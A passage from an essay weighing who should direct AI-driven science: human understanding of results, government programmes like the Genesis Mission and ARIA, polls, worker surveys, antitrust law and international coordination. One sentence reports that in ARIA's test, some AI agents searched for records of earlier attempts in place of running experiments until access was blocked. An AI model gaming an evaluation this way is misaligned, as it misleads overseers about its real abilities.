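| Deaths if the harm occurs | Chance of harm at which waiting breaks even |
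|---|---|
| 500,000 | 60% |
| 2 million | 15% |
| 10 million | 3% |
| 100 million | 0.3% |

A drug that only half a million seriously ill patients take cannot kill more than half a million people. Waiting would make sense only if the drug were very likely to be deadly. The case for waiting is much stronger for something that huge numbers of healthy people take, or that can spread by itself, such as an engineered virus. Some people would also accept a worse average result to avoid a small chance of an enormous disaster.

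So far the choice has been between explaining the pill before people take it and never explaining it. Heidari and Mohseni would allow people to take it while scientists work on the explanation. Doctors have used general anaesthesia and lithium (a treatment for bipolar disorder) this way, as they once used aspirin. Suppose that by studying the pill while people take it, scientists would discover the danger in time to prevent half the deaths.

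| Choice | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths from the pill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain first, then use | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Use now, never explain | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Use now, explain meanwhile | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

This reply removes most of the objection, because the best option is to use the pill while explaining it. Some of the objection remains, because involving people may also slow the research that leads to the pill. About 8,300 more people die for each month of delay. If people had to take part in the search to be able to explain the pill later, they could delay it by up to six months before the result was worse than never explaining it.

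Under the urgent-need exception, however, AI would do the research alone and people would explain the pill afterwards, which might save as many lives with no delay. On these numbers the exception is better than the rule, provided that enough people can still explain the pill. Unless there is another way to learn this skill, people have to learn it by doing ordinary, slower research. A society that used the exception for every disease could eventually run out of people able to explain the results, so patients themselves would have a reason to keep the exception rare.

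Heidari and Mohseni also argue that humanity's survival may depend on being able to repair or replace the systems it relies on. That is a good reason to preserve understanding in general, but it doesn't settle what to do about one pill. They concede that money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. If AI is better at discovery, scientists who switch to explaining results won't slow discovery much, but their salaries may still come out of the same budget as computers and laboratories.

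### Experts, machines and voters

Scientists have always relied on experts they cannot check, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on AI is different. When a biologist trusts a statistician, somebody still understands the method and can answer for it. If no person understands an AI's result, the whole community lacks that understanding, not just the scientist who uses the result. This argument is good for a system that cannot explain itself, but weaker for one that answers questions patiently and well. For the second kind of system, the main difference is independent checking. Other statisticians can catch a statistician's mistake, but if laboratories all depend on one AI system, there may be nobody outside it who can catch an error they share.

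A system that explains and criticises scientific claims might count as a member of the community, and then its understanding would count too. Heidari and Mohseni answer that understanding serves human ends only when people hold it. That seems too strong, because patients benefit from a doctor's understanding without sharing it. Their point about responsibility is better. Current AI systems cannot bear the consequences of a mistake, which is also the objection to listing Claude as an author. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this could change, and that people would then have to decide whether to share control over the direction of research with AI.

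Suppose instead that an AI knew what people value better than any funding committee does. Heidari and Mohseni would welcome its proposals but would not let it choose. They argue that even if a computer could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. This is their most convincing reply, since it holds however accurate the prediction becomes. But it doesn't justify the current system, in which scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected. It also doesn't protect scientists' work, because citizens could vote to cure a disease and leave all the research to machines.

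Scientists have also lost understanding before. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers can do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that such knowledge usually passed to other people, whereas AI can take over both a task and the checking of it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program, but AI may produce a proof whose strategy no one knows.

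This reply identifies a real difference, but sometimes nobody kept the knowledge. The Romans' method of making durable concrete was lost for more than a thousand years, which supports Heidari and Mohseni's fear more than the objection. Their rule is to explain first whatever would do the most damage if it failed, which is a practical way to decide which losses a field can accept.

### Pilots and students

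Dashun Wang, a Northwestern University researcher who studies how science works, takes a middle position. His *AI Agents are 'Aeroplanes for the Mind'* (2026) compares AI agents with aeroplanes because both take people further than earlier tools but do more damage when they crash. He argues that developers should design systems that preserve creativity, responsibility and surprise, and that complete automation should not be the central goal. According to Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026), he recommends a "pilot-in-command" model, in which a researcher leads a crew of AI agents.

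This model allows a great deal of automation, since a pilot can be in command while the autopilot flies most of the route. But Wang's reasons for keeping people in command are that agents are hard to control, may spread mistakes widely and lack people's creative spark, all of which could change. Evidence about creativity is already mixed. Kellogg Insight also describes a classroom test in which students had four minutes to list ten words as different from one another as possible. On average they matched an AI system, and only a few clearly beat it. Pilots must also practise to be able to take over in an emergency, and a researcher who never does an analysis herself would be in command only in name.

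Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, is more concerned about what research does for the people who do it. *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* argues that "doing science is not the same thing as producing science". A doctoral student writes a dissertation but also learns to think differently, partly through failed experiments and arguments over unclear data. Shah considers this change part of the value of science, so something would be lost if a system produced the same papers without the student, even if every paper was correct.

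Krenn and Champion have a similar worry, although they want to build artificial scientists. They ask what would motivate people whose role had shrunk "from active explorer to passive student". They recall a 2000 *Nature* story by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in which genetically modified "metahumans" have taken over research. Some ordinary scientists leave the field, and the rest interpret the metahumans' findings.

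One reply is that taxpayers and patients pay for knowledge and treatments, not for scientists' fulfilment, and that a researcher's sense of purpose is a poor reason to make a dying person wait. King says nobody should preserve inefficient work merely to preserve jobs, and expects new work in testing AI systems, supervising laboratories and investigating failures. The reply is strong where delay leads to deaths, but weaker in a field such as palaeontology, where a slower answer rarely harms anyone and much of the benefit lies in people making the discoveries themselves.

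Shah's concern is also partly about results. Jimenez and colleagues fear that scientists who hand the difficult thinking to AI will lose the patience and tolerance of uncertainty that lead to original ideas. If so, the public would lose too. But this argument holds only as long as people have ideas that AI doesn't, so, like the others, it could stop applying.

People still play chess, although none of them can beat the best programs. Unlike a chess player, who needs only an opponent, a biologist needs a laboratory that somebody must pay for. Governments might fund some human-led research as they fund orchestras, because people value taking part in it or following it, but probably not as much as they fund the search for treatments.

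Interpretation may offer more scientists a satisfying role than Chiang's story suggests. Krenn's group usually needed weeks to understand an experiment designed by its software, and often came away with new ideas they could use elsewhere. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for such work. It would be more satisfying for scientists who want to understand things than for those who, like Gowers, love solving problems. A very good Teacher AI could take over much of the interpretation too. Scientists would then be left to choose what to ask and what to do with the answers, which may need far fewer people than science employs now.

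## October 2025 to December 2026: who else has a say

If people's main part in research becomes choosing the questions, it matters a great deal who chooses them. AI developers make many of these choices now, although OpenAI's leaders have called for democratic limits on the most powerful systems. Governments, the public, workers and scientists also have claims to a say. Between October 2025 and December 2026, governments used far more power than the other three, but their most forceful interventions concerned the dangers of AI rather than its place in research.

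### Governments that pay for research

An elected government can claim to act for everyone it governs, and it spends their money on research. In the autumn of 2025, the European Commission, the British government and the US president announced programmes for AI in science within seven weeks of one another. All three fund some work on AI that assists scientists and some on AI that replaces them.

President Donald Trump launched the American programme, the Genesis Mission, on 24 November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform. The platform is to include AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, and tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation".

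The U.S. Department of Energy's list of goals, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, treats the "human-driven experimental process" as a bottleneck and proposes automating at least some of it so that scientists can explore more. One goal goes further by having AI agents invent and test ways to purify plutonium and show scientists only the best. The scientists would make the final choice but, like the oncologists in Google's leukaemia study, they would not see what the system had discarded.

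Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, called AI the newest instrument for researchers, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. But a report of one of his talks, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), describes AI systems carrying out the whole scientific method, from hypothesis to analysis. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella welcomes AI only as an instrument. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, she writes that replacing scientists would turn science into "a caricature of itself", because its authority rests on people who share aims and argue about standards.

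The early grants mostly pay for tools. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) includes one project with the company Lila Sciences to autonomously study how charge moves through semiconductors, and others that model vibration or the water cycle. The teams must also evaluate whether AI speeds up discovery. Four national laboratories are linking their automated equipment in a network that scientists elsewhere can use, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science*.

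Under the order, the energy secretary lists at least 20 problems for the mission, and the president's science adviser reviews the list and expands it with other agencies. The order gives the public and scientific societies no formal part in this. Congress has more influence because it controls the money. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by November 2026 about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies had committed another $2.5 billion, largely in computing and access to their models. But both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for the department's Genesis work.

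Britain has backed autonomy most openly. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) sets aside up to £137 million, promises a competition for autonomous laboratories, and offers to work with teams whose systems cover research from end to end. It also aims to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers in AI and science within five years. A government unit is already paying 18 early-career researchers to study how AI changes science, including its effects on researchers' creativity and wellbeing.

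The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) comes closest to human-led collaboration. It describes a new virtual institute, RAISE, as "by and for scientists", and calls for AI that is explainable and "human-centric". Yet RAISE's pilot, with a budget of about €108 million, also pays for laboratory automation.

Each programme cites foreign competition. Trump's order describes a race for global dominance, British ministers feared that more agile countries would get ahead of theirs, and the Commission noted that China and the United States had overtaken Europe. The competition is real, but each new programme also gives other governments a reason to spend more.

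### Governments that control access

The American government's most forceful interventions in 2026 had little to do with how scientists work. On 2 June Trump signed another order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days and that the companies wanted 14. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order's text rules out using it to require licences.

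Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the accompanying ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5, "chaotic". Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. By then OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary scheme had become an involuntary licensing system.

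Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the fact. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Officials reportedly settled the details of the voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An elected government has the authority to make rules, but a company can hardly follow rules it has not seen or challenge them in court.

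The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive practices, opened its own investigation that summer. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported in October, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

These measures govern danger, access and honesty towards customers. Suppose one AI system can hack expertly but does biology only when a biologist directs it, while another cannot hack but can run a biology institute alone. The June order would cover only the first, even though the second is the one that replaces scientists. Europe's AI Act has a much wider scope, but it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research.

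The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is relevant to whether anyone can steer AI, because it shows that a government can take two of the world's most capable models out of use for 19 days. But it is weak evidence that a government could restrain a whole industry for years.

### What the public has asked for

The public's claim is that people who will live with a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,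 the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

Keeping the two conditions separate is useful because scientists can judge whether a system is controllable, but their agreement would not show that people want it. But the statement does not define buy-in, which could mean a majority in a poll, a vote in a parliament or a referendum. The people of one country might also agree to something that endangers other countries.

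Polls are the nearest thing to a measure so far. The table paraphrases questions from the Pew Research Center, the Future of Life Institute, and Gallup, which worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank.

| Poll | US adults asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules; 9% as quickly as possible |
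| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned; 10% more excited; 38% equally both |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Should AI play a role in developing new medicines? | 66% at least a small role |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | Should developers build superhuman AI, and under what conditions? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% favour fast, unregulated development |

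Americans in these polls clearly preferred caution to speed, but the wording limits what a government could do with the answers. Gallup did not say how much more slowly AI would develop, so respondents may have imagined a delay of anything from a month to a decade. The institute's 64% combines people who would accept a superhuman AI after proof of safety with people who would never accept one. The institute also campaigns for one of the answers, though Gallup also found a preference for caution.

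None of the questions was about whether people should lead research. Someone who wants AI to help develop medicines could have in mind an AI that works with scientists or a laboratory that runs without them. The Commission's strategy cites a survey in which only 38% of Europeans trusted scientific discoveries made with AI, but that figure doesn't show whether supervision by scientists would reassure the rest. All these polls came before AI solved hundreds of mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

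### What workers want to keep

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked more precisely about substitution. They surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they performed, and asked 52 AI experts what AI agents could do. After considering how much they enjoyed the work and the risk of losing their jobs, workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Tax preparers, for example, were very keen to hand over appointment scheduling.

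The researchers also measured how much human agency people wanted, on a scale from H1 to H5. At H1 an AI agent does the whole task alone, at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot work without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

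This gap matters for the argument that the market will provide what people want. The researchers matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor, to the tasks their products might perform. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had relatively little wish to see automated. This is unsurprising, since employers usually buy the software that employees have to use.

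Workers know which parts of a job are tedious and which require judgement, and a bad decision harms them. But a survey of workers leaves out the people they serve. A technician may want to keep a task even if that makes a patient's test slower and less accurate, so her preference alone cannot settle who does it.

Strikes have been workers' strongest means of enforcement. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI, directly settling one question about augmentation and substitution. In 2022, about 48,000 academic employees of the University of California, including doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, struck for up to six weeks and won large pay rises. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so scientists who want a contract like the writers' have a reason to negotiate it before AI can do their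 work.

### What scientists can enforce

Scientists claim a say because they have the knowledge to tell a sound result from one that is only plausible. In *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Eren and Perez (2025) apply this argument to the institutions scientists run. Both work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is part of the Genesis Mission. They want funders to prefer projects that combine people and AI over pure automation, and journals to require a section listing what AI did and which people supervised it.

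They also propose independent committees for autonomous experiments, like those that review research on human subjects. Before approving a system, a committee would check that people could override it and that it could not easily help someone make a weapon. The laboratory would then introduce it in stages and keep a log of its decisions. Eren and Perez say that AI must not replace human judgement "at this time", so theirs is another argument that could later stop applying.

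Funders have the most power because they can refuse to pay. A professional body can expel a member or withhold a prize, but it has little power over companies, as the Leiden Declaration acknowledges.

Journals have sometimes forced companies to change. Drug companies used to publish their successful trials and leave the failures unpublished. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials whose sponsors had not registered them publicly at the start. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714. In 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many trials.

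The editors succeeded because companies needed respected journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. An AI company still needs those journals if it wants doctors to trust a new drug, but it doesn't need them to show investors that its model can prove theorems, because anyone can run the proof through a checker. Journals could therefore have some success demanding human explanation in medicine, while similar rules in mathematics would mostly bind mathematicians rather than AI companies.

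### Well-ordered science

Philip Kitcher offers a way to weigh these claims against one another. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he describes an imaginary discussion among people who represent the different outlooks in a society. They first say what they want research to achieve. Scientists then explain what is possible and why some obscure questions matter. The representatives also listen to one another's needs, revise their wishes and try to agree on priorities, voting if they can't. Experts estimate how likely each line of research is to succeed, and the representatives choose among them within moral limits.

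Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its actual priorities match the ones this discussion would have produced. The discussion is a standard for judging decisions made in other ways, so nobody has to hold it. He contrasts well-ordered science with elitism, in which scientists decide alone or with their funders, and with "vulgar democracy", in which people vote on their first, uninformed preferences. Polls about AI record roughly this kind of preference.

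His account keeps expert advice separate from the right to decide. But nobody can observe an imaginary discussion, so almost any funder can claim that its choices would have passed. The experts who inform the representatives can also steer them. This is a particular danger with AI because many of the best-informed experts work for its developers. If Polanyi was right that nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, the experts' estimates will also often be wrong.

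A real case suggests that people can get fairly close to the ideal. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which moves genes between organisms, and some scientists warned that it might create dangerous microbes. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents who did not work in the field. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards stricter than the federal ones. The city's 1977 ordinance covered everyone, including companies, which the federal rules did not bind. Informed public control did not drive the science away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

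### Should a public funder pay for an autonomous laboratory?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already faced a version of this decision. Late in 2025, ARIA's *AI Scientist* invited teams to propose projects in which an existing AI system would form a hypothesis, design and run the experiments, interpret the results and write the report. The laboratories would ideally be fully automated, and the report had to state exactly what any person did. ARIA offered up to £500,000 for up to nine months. It received 245 applications, its largest response to any call, and then doubled the budget to £6 million, according to ARIA's *AI in Science*. The 12 projects it chose include work on Alzheimer's disease, batteries and tiny crystals for display screens. Each team has one problem its system should be able to solve and one it will probably struggle with.

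**Experts** made this decision. Parliament gave ARIA unusual freedom from ministers and exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act so that specialists could take risks. Specialists can find out things that voters can't. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes placing the agency's own AI scientist in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws to discover by experiment. Using the model GPT-5.5, the system found all five laws in the chemistry world. In ecology, genetics and physics, it found no more than three with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

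That evidence is useful, but it overstates how well the systems perform. ARIA counted only the best of three attempts and did not penalise wrong answers. A system that proposed three true laws and ten false ones would score as well as one that proposed only the three true ones, but a real laboratory could waste months on the false ones. In early runs, some agents also looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, until ARIA blocked access. Experts are well placed to notice such problems, but they can't know from their expertise whether the public would rather spend the money on AI scientists or on young human ones.

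If consumers decided through their purchases, ARIA might not need to pay. The British strategy notes that Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and the group behind Robin had together raised almost $1 billion to automate discovery. Companies that expect to sell better screens can pay for the research themselves. But people with more money would have more influence, so this method would neglect diseases of the poor. Purchases also wouldn't show who people think should lead research, because a patient who needs a pill will buy it whether a person or a machine discovered it.

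Before letting everyone affected decide, which sounds fairer, the funder must identify them. An autonomous laboratory for Alzheimer's disease affects patients, the technicians it might replace, and neighbours if it handles dangerous material. Patients would outvote the technicians in a simple vote, but if each group had a veto, the technicians could deny patients a treatment. Hearing from all of them is still worthwhile, because a technician may know which unwritten safety step a robot would skip.

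After hearing this evidence, Kitcher's representatives would ask what else the money could buy. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, £6 million would employ 80 of them for nine months. The representatives might well still approve the trial, since it is short, tests the systems' weaknesses and shows how much of the work people still do. They would have reason to drop the research on display screens, which companies will pay for, and keep the research on Alzheimer's disease. For a permanent laboratory, they could demand published results, independent checks and places for students. On Kitcher's account, they could also legitimately decide that they want cures sooner and don't mind whether scientists take part.

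It was reasonable to leave a nine-month, £6 million experiment to experts, since a full public inquiry would have been excessive. That reasoning does not apply to the Genesis Mission, a programme of more than $5 billion. A few panels like the one in Cambridge would cost almost nothing by comparison, and they could consider the mission's priorities while officials can still change them.

### Slowing down together

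A funder can refuse to pay for an autonomous laboratory, but a company or another country may build it anyway. Likewise, if one AI developer slows down, others may not, and agreeing to slow down together may break the law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace.

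American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Executives can express the same opinion without having an agreement, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had made one. A pact to delay better models would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

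A pact to slow down deserves antitrust scrutiny because it could also protect the leading companies from newcomers and keep prices high. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, which could make it safer for companies to share test results. It would be safer to set a common limit on capability through legislation, which competitors may lawfully lobby for together. Antitrust law therefore favours leaving the decision to elected representatives, who have a better claim to make it than the companies do.

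National laws do not bind foreign developers, which is the main argument for an international body. Such a body could set common limits and inspect the largest data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The usual objection is that rivals will not slow down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned him that even the voluntary June order would hurt the United States in its race with China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also warned that restricting American models could hand Chinese competitors a victory.

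The strength of this objection depends on how much a lead is worth. Suppose two countries can each race or wait. Each values the outcome at 3 if both wait, 1 if both race, and 0 if it waits while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and only inspections with penalties could sustain an agreement. But if the country that races alone may lose control of its own system, its lead might be worth only 2. Each then prefers to wait as long as the other does, and an agreement mainly has to assure each side that the other is waiting. Governments that disagree about AI policy often disagree about which of these situations they are in.

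China has at least said it wants such a body. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Such an offer is easy to make, and a government may make it partly to gain influence over the rules, but others can test it by asking what inspections China would accept.

The objection is also weaker for much of science than for weapons. If a foreign autonomous laboratory publishes the cause of a disease, doctors everywhere can use the finding, and a country whose scientists still lead their own research loses prestige and perhaps some patents. An international body would also find it hard to settle who leads research. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't tell from the chips whether a scientist or an AI system chose last month's experiments. A national funder can require that information as a condition of its grants, as ARIA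 did, without waiting for other countries to agree.
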